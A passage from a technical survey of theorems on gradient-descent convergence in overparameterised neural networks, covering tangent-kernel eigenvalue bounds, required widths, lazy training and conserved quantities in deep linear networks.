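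For 50,000 examples, √n is about 224, but the theorem requires much larger widths. The product of the two widths must be much larger than n·log⁸n, and log⁸n is nearly 190 million. The theorem therefore describes how the required network size grows with the dataset, but it cannot guarantee a full-rank Jacobian for a network of practical size. In an experiment with three-layer sigmoid networks whose hidden widths both equalled d, the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel grew in proportion to d², as the theorem predicts.

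*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) gives a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel for deep networks with smooth, bounded activation functions and hidden layers of equal width m. The inputs must satisfy λ₁ > 0, where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of the n × n matrix of average products between a random first-layer unit's outputs on pairs of examples. If m is at least about n/λ₁, up to logarithmic factors, the smallest eigenvalue of the tangent kernel is at least of order mλ₁. The probability of failure falls exponentially with the width, compared with polynomially in an earlier bound by Banerjee and co-authors. The result also holds with higher probability than that of Bombari and colleagues, but it needs a larger network, with on the order of n² parameters when there are two or more hidden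 layers.

The constants in such theorems can be very large. *Verifying and Strengthening Neural Tangent Kernel Theory* (2026) presents a convergence theorem in the proof checker Lean, with every constant explicit. For tanh networks and a failure probability of 1 per cent, the theorem requires a width of at least 180 million for 16 examples and 390 million for 32, just to ensure that the initial kernel is close to its average. The theorem also assumes that the average kernel is positive definite. All these eigenvalue bounds hold at random initialisation, and whether they still hold during training is a separate problem.

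### Why near-duplicate inputs make σ small

Two nearly identical inputs have nearly identical rows in J. To turn this into a bound, take a vector v with entries 1/√2 and −1/√2 for examples i and k and zeros elsewhere. Then Jᵀv is the difference between the two rows, divided by √2. When p ≥ qn, σ is the smallest length of Jᵀv over all unit vectors v, so

σ ≤ ‖∇f(xᵢ) − ∇f(xₖ)‖/√2,

where the gradients are with respect to the parameters. For a smooth activation function, the difference shrinks in proportion to the distance δ between the inputs, and this bound on σ² shrinks like δ². With ReLU, some units are active on one of the two inputs but not on the other. Their share is proportional to δ, and they make the bound on σ² shrink only like δ.

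A linear model with inputs (1, 0) and (1, 0.01) has σ² of about 0.00005. If the targets are 1 and 0, the weights have to reach (1, −100), and the slow part of the loss takes about 7,000 units of time to halve. If both targets are 1 and training starts from zero weights, the slow part is only a tiny fraction of the loss. Near-duplicate inputs slow training mainly when their targets differ, although the general bound on the loss is weak in either case.

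*Bounds for the smallest eigenvalue of the NTK for arbitrary spherical data* (Karhadkar, Murray and Montúfar, 2024) gives upper and lower bounds on the smallest eigenvalue for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and arbitrary inputs of length 1. The eigenvalue is at most of order δ′, the smallest distance between two inputs. If every input is at least δ away from every other input and its negative, the eigenvalue is at least of order δ²/d³, up to logarithmic factors. A width of order nd³/δ² is enough for both bounds, again up to logarithmic factors.

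Earlier bounds required d to grow with n, at least like log n. The dimension matters in the 2024 result because more examples on a sphere of fixed dimension have to lie closer together. For n random points on an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, the smallest eigenvalue lies between orders 1/n² and 1/n, so a hundred times as much data lowers the upper bound by a factor of 100 and the lower bound by a factor of 10,000. If d grows like log n, the eigenvalue stays roughly constant. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also considers the case where the smallest eigenvalue tends to zero as the dataset grows, and limits the effect on the network's predictions by choosing how long to train.

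The 2023 guarantee of full rank is also weaker when inputs are close together. A random ReLU unit without a bias distinguishes two inputs separated by an angle ω with probability ω/π, so γ is at most ω/π. If two inputs are one degree apart, the factor 8/γ² in the required width is at least 259,200.

### The shape of the zero-loss set

By the implicit function theorem, interpolating solutions form a surface of dimension p − qn near any solution where J has full rank. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (Cooper, 2018) uses Sard's theorem to show that, for networks with smooth activation functions and more parameters than targets, J has full rank at every interpolating solution for almost all targets. The exceptions are the outputs at parameters where J is rank-deficient, which form a set of volume zero in the space of targets. For all other targets, the zero-loss set is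 either empty or a smooth surface of dimension p − qn.

In the three-parameter network with outputs ca and cb, the only exceptional pair of targets is (0, 0). The solutions are then the plane c = 0 and the line a = b = 0, which meet at the origin and so do not form a smooth surface. Any other pair of targets, however close to (0, 0), gives a smooth curve, of dimension 3 − 2 = 1. Class labels are specific numbers such as 0 and 1, so the theorem does not rule out that they are exceptional. It guarantees only that some arbitrarily small change to the labels would avoid the problem.

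Cooper shows that at a solution where the Jacobian has full rank, the Hessian has qn positive eigenvalues and p − qn zero eigenvalues. If the CIFAR-10 network used a smooth activation function, each such solution would have 500,000 directions in which the loss curves upwards and 1,078,506 in which it is flat to second order.

Sard's theorem does not show that any solution exists. Cooper proves that solutions exist for a class of smooth ReLU-like activation functions when the last hidden layer has at least n units. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) predicts that solutions exist at much smaller widths.

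The theorem also allows bad stationary points away from the solutions. Chen shows that where J loses rank, these points are also generically not isolated. In the three-parameter network with targets 1 and −1, every point (t, t, 0) is stationary with loss 1, so there is a line of bad stationary points as well as the smooth curve of exact fits.

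## Very wide networks: keeping the kernel bounded below during training

At random initialisation, a sufficiently wide network has a full-rank Jacobian J whose smallest singular value σ is well above zero. The argument for zero loss requires σ to stay above a positive bound throughout training, but fitting the data moves the parameters and so changes J. Proofs for very wide networks show that the parameters move too little to change J much.

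### A ball the flow cannot leave

Suppose that J changes at a rate of at most β per unit of distance, so that

‖J(θ) − J(θ₀)‖ ≤ β‖θ − θ₀‖,

where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. A change of norm s lowers the smallest singular value of a matrix by at most s. If σ₀ is the value of σ at the start, then σ is at least σ₀ − βR at distance R, and therefore at least σ₀/2 throughout the ball of radius σ₀/(2β).

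While σ ≥ σ₀/2, gradient flow travels at most 2‖r(0)‖/σ₀, by the earlier bound on the length of its path. This distance fits inside the ball if 2‖r(0)‖/σ₀ ≤ σ₀/(2β), which is the same as

‖r(0)‖ ≤ σ₀²/(4β).

The reasoning looks circular, because σ stays large only if the parameters stay close to the start, and they stay close only if σ stays large. It is sound for the reason given earlier: inside the ball, the path is always shorter than the radius, so the flow never reaches the boundary. Therefore

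L(t) ≤ e^(−σ₀²t/2) L(0).

For the output ab with target 1, β = 1 and the ball condition is again a² + b² ≥ 4|ab − 1|.

The factor 4 comes from using the single value σ₀/2 for the whole ball. If we use the bound σ₀ − βρ, which decreases with distance ρ, its integral from 0 to σ₀/β is σ₀²/(2β), and the flow converges to zero loss whenever ‖r(0)‖ is below that value. No larger threshold on ‖r(0)‖ would work for every model. For example, a model with output θ − θ²/2 that starts at θ = 0 has σ₀ = β = 1, but its output never exceeds ½, so it cannot fit any target above ½.

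### Why J changes slowly in a wide network

Take a network with one output and one hidden layer of m units,

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ aᵣ φ(wᵣ·x),

where φ is a smooth activation function, the inputs have length 1, and training changes only the hidden weights wᵣ. The output weights aᵣ are random signs, +1 or −1, that stay fixed. The derivative of the output with respect to wᵣ is aᵣφ′(wᵣ·x)x/√m. Each entry of the kernel JJᵀ is therefore an average over the hidden units, and by the law of large numbers it settles at a fixed value as m grows. Write λ₀ for the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel, so that σ₀² ≈ λ₀.

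To bound β, suppose that |φ″| ≤ B. Moving wᵣ by a distance s changes its part of each row of J by at most Bs/√m. Adding up the squares over all units and all n rows gives

β ≤ B√(n/m).

A wider network therefore has about the same σ₀ but a smaller β. The initial outputs have size about 1 at any width, because the random signs cancel, so ‖r(0)‖ is of order √n. Up to constant factors, the ball condition becomes √n ≤ λ₀√(m/n), or

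m ≥ n²/λ₀².

A simple model with output (a₁b₁ + … + aₘbₘ)/√m and a single target of 1 illustrates the effect. All 2m parameters start at standard normal values. In this model, β is exactly 1/√m and σ₀² is the average of aᵣ² + bᵣ², which is about 2, so the ball condition is roughly |r(0)| ≤ √m/2. About 18 per cent of random starts satisfy the exact condition when m = 1. More than 99.9 per cent do when m = 100, because √m/2 is then 5 while the initial output is roughly standard normal.

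The total distance the parameters move does not shrink as the network gets wider. Liu and colleagues point out that every solution is at least ‖r(0)‖/σ from the initial parameters, where σ is the largest singular value that J attains in the region, and this bound does not decrease with width. But more weights share the movement, so a single weight changes by only about 1/√m.

The same holds for deep networks with smooth activation functions and a linear output layer. If the network has L hidden layers of width at least m, then within distance R of a random start, the matrix of second derivatives of each output has norm of order R^(3L)/√m, up to logarithmic factors. This norm measures how fast the corresponding row of J can change, so β again shrinks like 1/√m.

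### ReLU networks and switching units

For ReLU units, φ′ jumps from 0 to 1, so J is discontinuous and no finite β exists. Du and colleagues used the network above with ReLU units and Gaussian hidden weights. Instead of using β, they counted how many units switch on or off.

Each entry of the kernel is the inner product xᵢ·xₖ times the fraction of units that are active on both inputs. As the width grows, the kernel approaches the matrix with entries

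Hᵢₖ = xᵢ·xₖ (π − ω)/(2π),

where ω is the angle between xᵢ and xₖ. With two orthogonal inputs, its smallest eigenvalue λ₀ is ½. At an angle of 60 degrees λ₀ is ⅓, and at one degree it is about 0.003.

Du and colleagues prove that λ₀ is positive if no two inputs are parallel. This condition excludes opposite inputs, x and −x, as well as duplicates. A single opposite pair would not make H singular, but three such pairs in the plane do. Zou and Gu (2019) prove in *An Improved Analysis of Training Over-parameterized Deep Neural Networks* that λ₀ is at least of order δ/n² if all inputs have length 1, share one positive constant coordinate and lie at least δ apart.

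The proof then combines three estimates, which hold together with probability at least 1 − ε:

- With a width of order (n²/λ₀²)·log(n/ε), the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel is at least ¾λ₀ at the start.
- A unit can switch on example i only if its weight vector moves by at least |wᵣ(0)·xᵢ|, and for Gaussian weights this number is below R with probability at most about 0.8R. If no weight vector moves further than a distance of order ελ₀/n², so few units switch that the smallest eigenvalue stays above λ₀/2.
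- As long as it does, no weight vector moves further than a distance of order √n·‖r(0)‖/(λ₀√m), because each receives only a 1/√m share of the gradient.

Since ‖r(0)‖² is at most of order n/ε, the distance in the last estimate is smaller than the one in the middle estimate if

m ≥ C·n⁶/(λ₀⁴ε³)

for some constant C. The circular argument then closes as before, and the flow satisfies L(t) ≤ e^(−λ₀t)L(0). For gradient descent, Du and colleagues prove at the same width that a step size η of order λ₀/n² multiplies the loss by at most 1 − ηλ₀/2 at each step. Cutting the loss by a fixed factor therefore takes on the order of n²/λ₀² steps. Gradient flow on both layers together reaches the same rate if the width is larger by a logarithmic factor.

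The diagonal entries of H are all ½, so λ₀ cannot exceed ½. For 1,000 examples, n⁶/λ₀⁴ is therefore at least 1.6 × 10¹⁹, before including C and ε. This number is so large partly because the proof bounds the change in an eigenvalue by the sum of the changes in all n² entries of the kernel. Du and colleagues write that they chose the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof clean, and that they expected better bounds to reduce the width.

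They also trained networks of different widths on 1,000 random inputs with random targets. In wider networks the loss fell faster, fewer units switched, and the weight vectors moved less. These results agree with the mechanism of the proof but do not test the required width.

Li and Liang had observed earlier in 2018 that most units in a wide network never switch during training. But the width their theorem requires grows as the target loss shrinks, so the theorem does not prove that any finite network reaches zero loss. Du and colleagues removed this dependence.

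### Infinite width and deep networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) introduced the kernel by that name in *Neural Tangent Kernel* and studied deep networks in the limit of infinite width. *Exact Convergence Rates of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) restates their theorem that, as the widths of all hidden layers go to infinity, the kernel converges to a fixed matrix K at every time up to a chosen T. K does not depend on the random weights. In this limit, the residual r obeys dr/dt = −Kr, as it would in a linear model.

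Later papers disagree about what this theorem proves. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, describe it as global convergence for networks of infinite width. Du, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, say that it does not establish convergence to a global minimiser. Their objection is sound for any network of finite width. The theorem fixes the training time before letting the width grow, so it leaves open whether a network of fixed width drifts away from the infinite-width limit when trained indefinitely. The ball argument closes this gap by bounding the path over infinite time.

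Both of these later papers, which appeared in the same month, extended the finite-width proofs to deep networks. Allen-Zhu and colleagues study ReLU networks whose inputs are at least δ apart, and bound the gradient from below instead of the kernel. They prove a local PL inequality: within a small distance of a random start, ‖∇L‖² is at least a constant times δm/(qn²) times the loss, where q is the number of outputs.

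The main difficulty is depth. In a crude estimate, each layer multiplies the effect of a weight change by a constant, so the required width grows exponentially with the number of layers. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that the effect grows only polynomially with depth if the weights stay near their random starting values. Their theorems also cover training on random batches, convolutional and residual networks, and classification with cross-entropy, where the trained network classifies every training example correctly.

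Du, Lee and colleagues use smooth activation functions and follow the kernel during training, as in the proof for one hidden layer. The width their proof requires grows exponentially with depth for ordinary deep networks, but only as the square of the depth for residual networks, in which each layer adds a small correction to its input. They present this as an explanation of why residual networks are easier to train.

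Allen-Zhu and colleagues dispute the comparison. For ReLU networks, their own bounds are polynomial in depth with or without residual connections. They also object that the other paper's bounds depend on the smallest eigenvalue of a complicated kernel defined layer by layer, and that this eigenvalue may shrink quickly with depth. A third proof from 2018, by Zou and co-authors, also treats deep ReLU networks and emphasises other loss functions, such as the hinge loss for classification.

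### How wide is wide enough

These widths are far larger than the widths at which networks fit their data in practice. *Towards moderate overparameterization* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2019) narrowed the gap for networks with one hidden layer. The factor √n in the earlier bound on β is often larger than necessary and can be replaced by the largest singular value of the n × d input matrix. For random inputs on a sphere in d dimensions, this value is only about √(n/d), and λ₀ is roughly constant. The ball condition then requires md ≥ Cn², where md is the number of hidden weights and C is a constant.

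Oymak and Soltanolkotabi prove this for gradient descent with softplus activation, if n lies between d and a constant times d². The weights move a distance of order √n, much less than the length √(md) of the initial weight vector, and each fixed reduction in the loss takes on the order of n/d steps. For ReLU, they need md ≥ Cn⁴/d². In their experiments, gradient descent fitted the data once the number of parameters exceeded n by a constant factor.

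For deep ReLU networks, Zou and Gu reduced the required width's dependence on n from n^24 to n^8. They proved a stronger lower bound on the gradient and a tighter bound on the length of the optimisation path, so their estimates only have to hold in a smaller region around the initialisation.

Liu and colleagues derive a width from the PL inequality. If the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel starts at λ₀, it stays above μ < λ₀ within distance R of initialisation when the width is of order nR^(6L+2)/(λ₀ − μ)², up to logarithmic factors. For gradient descent, R is proportional to ‖r(0)‖/μ. Their final formula has only one factor of n because they treat ‖r(0)‖ as a constant. Since ‖r(0)‖ normally grows like √n, the power of n is actually at least 3L + 2.

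The table leaves out constants, logarithms and the probability of failure. Its last column evaluates only the powers of n and d for CIFAR-10, which has n = 50,000 images and d = 3,072 input coordinates. These values are useful for comparing the formulas, but the theorems are not known to hold at those widths.

| Result | Network | Width m | Powers of n and d only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | one hidden layer, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ | 2 × 10²⁸ |
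| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | deep, ReLU | qn²⁴L¹²/δ⁸ | 6 × 10¹¹² |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | deep, smooth | 2^O(L)·n⁴/λ₀⁴ | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | residual, smooth | n⁴L², times a factor that depends on the data | 6 × 10¹⁸ |
| Zou and Gu | deep, ReLU | qn⁸L¹²/δ⁴ | 4 × 10³⁷ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer, softplus, random inputs | n²/d | 8 × 10⁵ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | one hidden layer, ReLU, random inputs | n⁴/d³ | 2 × 10⁸ |
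| Liu and colleagues | deep, smooth | at least n^(3L+2), times a factor that depends on λ₀ | 3 × 10²³ for L = 1 |

By comparison, a network with one output and one hidden layer needs only 17 hidden units to have more hidden weights than there are images. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials may be too large for practical use, and attribute most of the size to a worst-case treatment of the kinks in ReLU.

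More recent bounds have mainly reduced the width needed for the kernel to be well conditioned at initialisation. The bound of Tsipory and colleagues, for example, needs a width of only about n/λ₁ at that stage, with λ₁ as defined earlier. In the simple calculation above, keeping the kernel well conditioned during training takes a width of about n²/λ₀², so this step determines the overall width required. Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, still describes the widths in this theory as typically high-order polynomials in the number of examples, the depth and the inverse of the angle between inputs.

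For networks with slightly too few parameters to have a full-rank Jacobian, Liu and colleagues suggest requiring the PL inequality only where the loss is above some small ε. Gradient descent then reaches loss ε at a linear rate. They conjecture that many large models behave this way until training stops, but they do not derive the condition for such models.

### Lazy training

The ball argument succeeds because the network behaves almost like a linear model. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, called this behaviour *lazy training*. They compare a network with its linearisation at the start,

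f(θ₀) + J(θ₀)(θ − θ₀),

and call training lazy if the two follow nearly the same path until it stops. For the squared loss, this happens when

‖r(0)‖·‖D²f(θ₀)‖/‖J(θ₀)‖²

is much smaller than 1, where ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ is the rate at which J changes at the start. The ball condition requires ‖r(0)‖β/σ₀² to be at most ¼. Since σ₀ is at most ‖J(θ₀)‖, every start that satisfies the ball condition also has a laziness ratio of at most ¼. As the width grows, the ratio tends to zero. The proofs therefore cover lazy networks by construction.

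Chizat and colleagues argue that the cause is the scale of the output, not the number of parameters as such. Multiply the output of any model by α. Both J and its rate of change grow by the factor α, so the ball condition becomes

‖αf(θ₀) − y‖ ≤ ασ₀²/(4β).

If the output is zero and J has full rank at initialisation, a large enough α always satisfies this condition. A narrow network can therefore have the same guarantee as a very wide one.

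The earlier function f(u, v) = v⁴ − 2v² − e^(−u) shows how scaling can make a target reachable. Training from (0, ½) raises the output from −1.4375 towards 0, so it never reaches a target of 1. If we subtract the initial output and multiply by α, the parameters follow the same path, but the output rises from 0 towards 1.4375α. It therefore reaches the target for any α above 0.70.

Lazy training still needs full rank to reach a global minimum in general. Chizat and colleagues prove that without full rank, a lazy gradient flow converges to a local minimum that is generally not global. A wide network also need not train lazily. If the sum over its m hidden units is scaled by 1/m instead of 1/√m, the weights move substantially during training however large m is.

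Chizat and colleagues object mainly that lazy networks learn few features. In ordinary training, hidden units can turn towards the input directions that matter for the task, but in lazy training they stay close to their random starting directions. The researchers trained networks with 50 hidden ReLU units on 1,000 inputs with 100 coordinates each, using targets from a network with three units. Larger initial weights made training lazier and increased the error on new data.

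They also compared standard image networks on CIFAR-10 with nearly linear versions, which they obtained by setting α = 10⁷. They widened the layers of both types of network by a factor of seven or eight and trained each until its accuracy on new images levelled off:

| Network | Training accuracy, % | Test accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, standard | 99.9 | 89.7 |
| VGG-11, linearised | 61.0 | 61.7 |
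| ResNet-18, standard | 99.4 | 91.0 |
| ResNet-18, linearised | 55.0 | 56.7 |

The linearised networks did badly even compared with other linear methods. Two older linear methods that do not train their features had reached test accuracies of 82.3 and 84.2 per cent.

Training accuracy matters more than test accuracy for the question of zero loss. The linearised networks had more than enough parameters to fit the training images, yet they classified only 55 to 61 per cent of them correctly. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, meaning that some singular values of J are very small compared with the largest. This is consistent with the convergence theorems, which guarantee only a very slow rate when σ is tiny. But the standard networks fitted nearly all of the same images, so their success must depend on changes in J that the lazy theory treats as a small error.

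One reply is that the kernel need not stay nearly constant because, as Liu and colleagues stress, convergence needs only a lower bound on its smallest eigenvalue. Suppose a wide, nearly linear network outputs z, and a final nonlinear unit returns z + z³. The unit's slope, 1 + 3z², is never below 1, so adding the unit cannot lower σ, but the kernel grows by a factor of 16 as z moves from 0 to 1. The reply is correct, but the proof still relies on a nearly linear network inside the larger one.

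Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that practical training often leaves the neighbourhood covered by their theorem. They plotted the loss around points on the training paths of several image networks, including one with 19 layers, and found that the gradient remained large enough to reduce the loss well outside this neighbourhood. The plots cover only two directions at a time, at six moments in training, so they are only suggestive evidence about how the loss behaves in spaces with millions of dimensions. They also cite follow-up results for three-layer networks that a fixed kernel cannot match.

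Another reply concerns the experiments, where some of the gap in the table comes from using architectures that linearise badly. Chizat and colleagues themselves cite a linearised convolutional network by Arora and co-authors, designed to avoid poor conditioning, that reached 77.4 per cent accuracy on new CIFAR-10 images. This is still more than ten percentage points below the standard networks.

Chizat and colleagues accept that standard networks become lazy as all their layers get wider, but they claim that the networks that perform well are far from this limit. Wang (2026) takes a similar view and replaces the fixed lower bound near initialisation with a PL-type inequality whose constant depends on the current parameters.

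## Convergence proofs that let the weights move far

The proofs for very wide networks bound σ away from zero by showing that all the weights stay near their starting values. Other proofs use the structure of the network or quantities that training conserves. The structural proofs still confine the weights to a ball around their starting values, but they need at most one wide layer. The proofs based on conserved quantities allow the weights to grow to many times their starting size.

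### One wide layer followed by narrowing layers

In *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer*, Nguyen and Mondelli (2020) study deep networks whose first hidden layer has at least n units. From the second hidden layer on, no layer may be wider than the one before it. For the CIFAR-10 images, the widths could be 50,000, 100, 50 and 10. The activation function's slope must change smoothly and stay between a positive number s and 1, as in a smoothed leaky ReLU, which keeps a small positive slope for negative inputs.

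Let W₁, …, W_H be the weight matrices and F the matrix of the first hidden layer's outputs, with one row per example. If F has rank n, some change in W₂ produces any desired change in the inputs to the second hidden layer. The narrowing layers can turn such changes into any change in the network's outputs, provided that their weight matrices have full rank. In numbers,

σ ≥ σ_min(F) · s^(H−2) · σ_min(W₃) ⋯ σ_min(W_H),

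where σ_min denotes the smallest singular value of a matrix. The rows of F take the place of the linearly independent inputs in Chen and Moore's theorem, so the inputs themselves can be linearly dependent.

The proof then uses induction on the steps of gradient descent. While σ_min(F) and the other singular values in the bound are at least half their starting values, the loss shrinks by a fixed factor per step. The total length of the steps is therefore too short for any of these singular values to fall below half its starting value. The first two weight matrices each move by at most 1, and each later one by at most half its smallest singular value.

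A first layer of exactly n units is enough for certain initialisations, such as a random W₁, W₂ = 0, and large multiples of the identity matrix for the later layers. The network's output is then zero, so the initial residual does not depend on the later weights, while σ grows with them. Chizat and colleagues used the same effect when they multiplied the output by a large α. This initialisation therefore makes training lazy, even though only one layer is wide.

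With standard random initialisation, where each weight has variance one over the number of inputs to its layer, the first layer needs a width of order n²·2^O(H)/λ₁², with λ₁ defined as in the bound of Tsipory and colleagues. Nguyen and Mondelli prove that λ₁ stays above a positive constant for random inputs if n grows at most polynomially with the number of coordinates. For CIFAR-10, n² alone is 2.5 billion, but the widths of the other layers do not have to grow with n.

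The theorem does not cover ReLU, because its slope can be zero and a layer may then block some changes completely. Nguyen and Mondelli consider this a more fundamental obstacle than ReLU's kink at zero. The theorem also excludes duplicate inputs, even if they have the same target, because they give F two equal rows.

### Chatterjee's criterion and positive weights

Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, gives a criterion that one can check around a single starting point. Take a ball of radius R around θ₀, and let α be the greatest lower bound of ‖∇L‖²/L over the points in the ball with positive loss. If

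4L(θ₀) < R²α,

then gradient flow never leaves the ball, the loss is at most e^(−αt)L(θ₀), and the parameters converge to an interpolating solution. The criterion applies to any non-negative, twice continuously differentiable function, and a version of it covers gradient descent with small enough steps.

For the squared loss, the criterion includes the ball condition from the analysis of gradient flow. If σ ≥ σ\* in the ball, α is at least 2σ\*², so the inequality holds whenever ‖r(0)‖ < σ\*R. But α depends only on the residuals that occur in the ball, so it can be positive even if J never has full rank. This can happen for the training set with a duplicated photograph if both copies have the same label.

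Chatterjee applies the criterion to networks of any fixed width and depth with one output, linearly independent inputs, and smooth, strictly increasing activation functions that are zero at zero. The start has three ingredients:

- The first-layer weights and all biases are zero, so the output is zero for every example.
- The weights between hidden layers are positive.
- The output weights are positive and large.

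The derivative of the output with respect to a first-layer weight is an input coordinate times a sum over all paths from the weight's hidden unit to the output. Each path contributes a product of weights and activation slopes. If all these factors are positive, so is the sum. Since the inputs are also linearly independent, J has full rank. Larger output weights raise α but leave the initial loss unchanged, so the criterion holds once they are large enough. Chatterjee describes the proof as in the spirit of lazy training.

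If the three-parameter network with outputs ca and cb starts at (0, 0, A), the smallest value of σ = |c| within distance R is A − R, so the criterion becomes ‖y‖ < R(A − R). The best choice is R = A/2, which gives ‖y‖ < A²/4. When both targets equal 1, the criterion requires an initial output weight A above 2.38. But the earlier conservation argument shows that the flow from A = 1 also converges, whatever the targets are.

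Chatterjee proves convergence from a standard Gaussian start only with positive probability. The proof requires every weight after the first layer to start in an interval of positive numbers. A network with two hidden layers of five units and one output has 30 such weights, so this happens in fewer than one in a billion random starts. In experiments with networks of this size, the loss fell exponentially over several orders of magnitude when these weights started positive, but did not consistently reach zero from standard random starts. *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent under a Local Łojasiewicz Condition* extends the theory to random batches, under an additional assumption about the loss. It also proves convergence with positive probability, by showing that the whole path has some chance of staying in the ball.

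### Conserved quantities in deep linear networks

A deep linear network multiplies its input by W = W_H ⋯ W₁. The squared loss is convex in W but not jointly in the factors. With more examples than input coordinates, J cannot have full rank, so the theorems below are about reaching the lowest loss the network can achieve, which is usually positive.

Multiplying one layer by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse leaves W unchanged. Because of this symmetry, gradient flow conserves the matrix

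Wⱼ₊₁ᵀWⱼ₊₁ − WⱼWⱼᵀ

for each pair of adjacent layers. For the output ab, this is the difference of squares that kept σ above zero. A network is *balanced* if all these matrices are zero. Its layers then have the same nonzero singular values, which are the H-th roots of those of W. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, a balanced network therefore keeps its layers well conditioned as long as W stays away from losing rank.

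Arora and co-authors used this in 2019 to prove linear convergence for gradient descent. They assume whitened data, for which the loss equals ½‖W − Φ‖² up to a constant, where Φ is the best linear fit and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The initial W has *deficiency margin* c > 0 if

‖W − Φ‖ ≤ σ_min(Φ) − c.

The loss never increases, so W never gets further from Φ, and the smallest singular value of W stays at or above c. For gradient flow from a balanced start, the excess loss then falls at least as fast as e^(−2c^(2−2/H)t). The theorem for gradient descent allows a slightly unbalanced start but requires small steps.

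The result applies only if W starts closer to Φ than any rank-deficient matrix is. In the model with output ab and target 1, the starting point (a, b) = (1, −1) is balanced, but its product, −1, is further from 1 than 0 is. The flow from there converges to the saddle at the origin.

Nguegnang, Rauhut and Terstiege (2024), in *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, do not require the network to start near the best fit. In discrete time, gradient descent no longer conserves the matrices above, because their changes of order η cancel but those of order η² remain. Each step also lowers the loss by at least a fixed fraction of η‖∇L‖², so the changes to the matrices over the whole run add up to at most a multiple of η times the initial loss. Small enough steps therefore keep the matrices bounded, which also bounds the weights, and gradient descent converges to a stationary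 point. With a suitable choice of constants, the permitted step size shrinks with depth like 1/H³.

Nguegnang and colleagues determine which stationary points occur by using theorems that gradient descent avoids *strict* saddles, where the Hessian has a negative eigenvalue, from almost every starting point. For two layers, this proves that gradient descent converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point in a bounded set, with a constant step size small enough for the whole set. The theorem gives no convergence rate. For three or more layers, it proves only that W converges to the best fit among matrices of some rank, which may be lower than the maximum the network allows.

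The extra difficulty appears with scalar weights and target 1. For the output ab, the Hessian of the loss at the origin has eigenvalues 1 and −1, so the saddle is strict. For the output abc, the Hessian there is zero, so the theorems on strict saddles do not apply. In *The Riemannian Geometry Associated to Gradient Flows of Linear Convolutional Networks*, Achour, Kohn and Rauhut (2026) still call it an open question whether gradient flow reaches the highest possible rank from almost every start. They show that for some convolutional networks on one-dimensional signals, with enough generic data, the flow from a generic start does not converge to the zero function.

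Even when the flow avoids such a saddle, it can be slow nearby. Wendin and Altafini (2025), in *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks*, report that a non-strict saddle often creates a plateau where a user may stop training too early. They also report that networks that start near the origin typically move from saddle to saddle, learning the singular values of the input-output data one at a time, from largest to smallest.

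### An explicit rate for two-layer linear networks

For two linear layers, Zhang and Peyré (2026), in *Global Exponential Convergence of Two-Layer Linear Network Training*, replace convergence from almost every start with an explicit rate. Their network has m hidden units. Unit i has an incoming weight vector uᵢ and an outgoing weight vector vᵢ, and the network multiplies its input by the average of the matrices vᵢuᵢᵀ. Let U be the average of uᵢuᵢᵀ and V the average of vᵢvᵢᵀ. If E is the gradient of the loss with respect to the network's matrix S, then

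dS/dt = −(EU + VE),

with time scaled so that the speed does not depend on m. The matrices U and V control how fast S moves, and training could slow down or stop if they became nearly singular.

Conservation laws for the joint covariance matrix of the incoming and outgoing weights prevent this. They provide two numbers, fixed at the start, such that no eigenvalue of U ever falls below the first and no eigenvalue of V below the second. Call the sum of these numbers g. The loss then falls at a rate of at least g‖E‖². If the loss also satisfies the PL inequality with constant κ as a function of S, the excess loss is at most

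e^(−2κgt)

times its starting value. For the squared loss, κ is the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix. If all weights start uncorrelated with variance v, then g = 2v and the exponent is −4κvt.

With one input coordinate and one output, each unit has two scalar weights aᵢ and bᵢ, and

g = √((p + q)² − 4z²),

where p, q and z here stand for the averages of aᵢ², bᵢ² and aᵢbᵢ. For a single unit this is |a² − b²|, the bound found earlier. It is zero at (1, −1). Adding a second unit that starts at (1, 1) gives p = q = 1 and z = 0, so g = 2 and the flow reaches every target.

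In the same example, suppose that p = q = 1 and z = 0 at the start, κ = 1 and the target is 100. By the end of training, p and q have grown to about 100, so typical weights are ten times larger. The loss still falls at least as fast as e^(−4t), the same guarantee as for a target of 0.1.

A random start with variance v has nearly the same rate with high probability if the width is at least a constant times the number of input coordinates plus outputs. This required width does not depend on the number of training examples. Some condition on the start is still necessary. Suppose that every uᵢ and vᵢ points along the first coordinate, that the incoming and outgoing weights are uncorrelated, so S starts at zero, and that the target matrix's only nonzero entry is in the second row and second column. Then E maps each uᵢ to zero and Eᵀ maps each vᵢ to zero, so g = 0 and the flow is stationary at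 positive loss.

Zhang and Peyré also prove linear convergence for gradient descent, but the step size in their theorem can be extremely small. For uncorrelated weights with variance 1 and the loss ½‖S − S\*‖², with S starting at zero, the theorem permits steps of about 0.0005 in the scaled time if ‖S\*‖ = 1, but only about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ if ‖S\*‖ = 4. The permitted step shrinks this quickly because the bound on the accumulated error in the conserved quantities grows exponentially with the initial distance to the target.

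### Infinitely many hidden units

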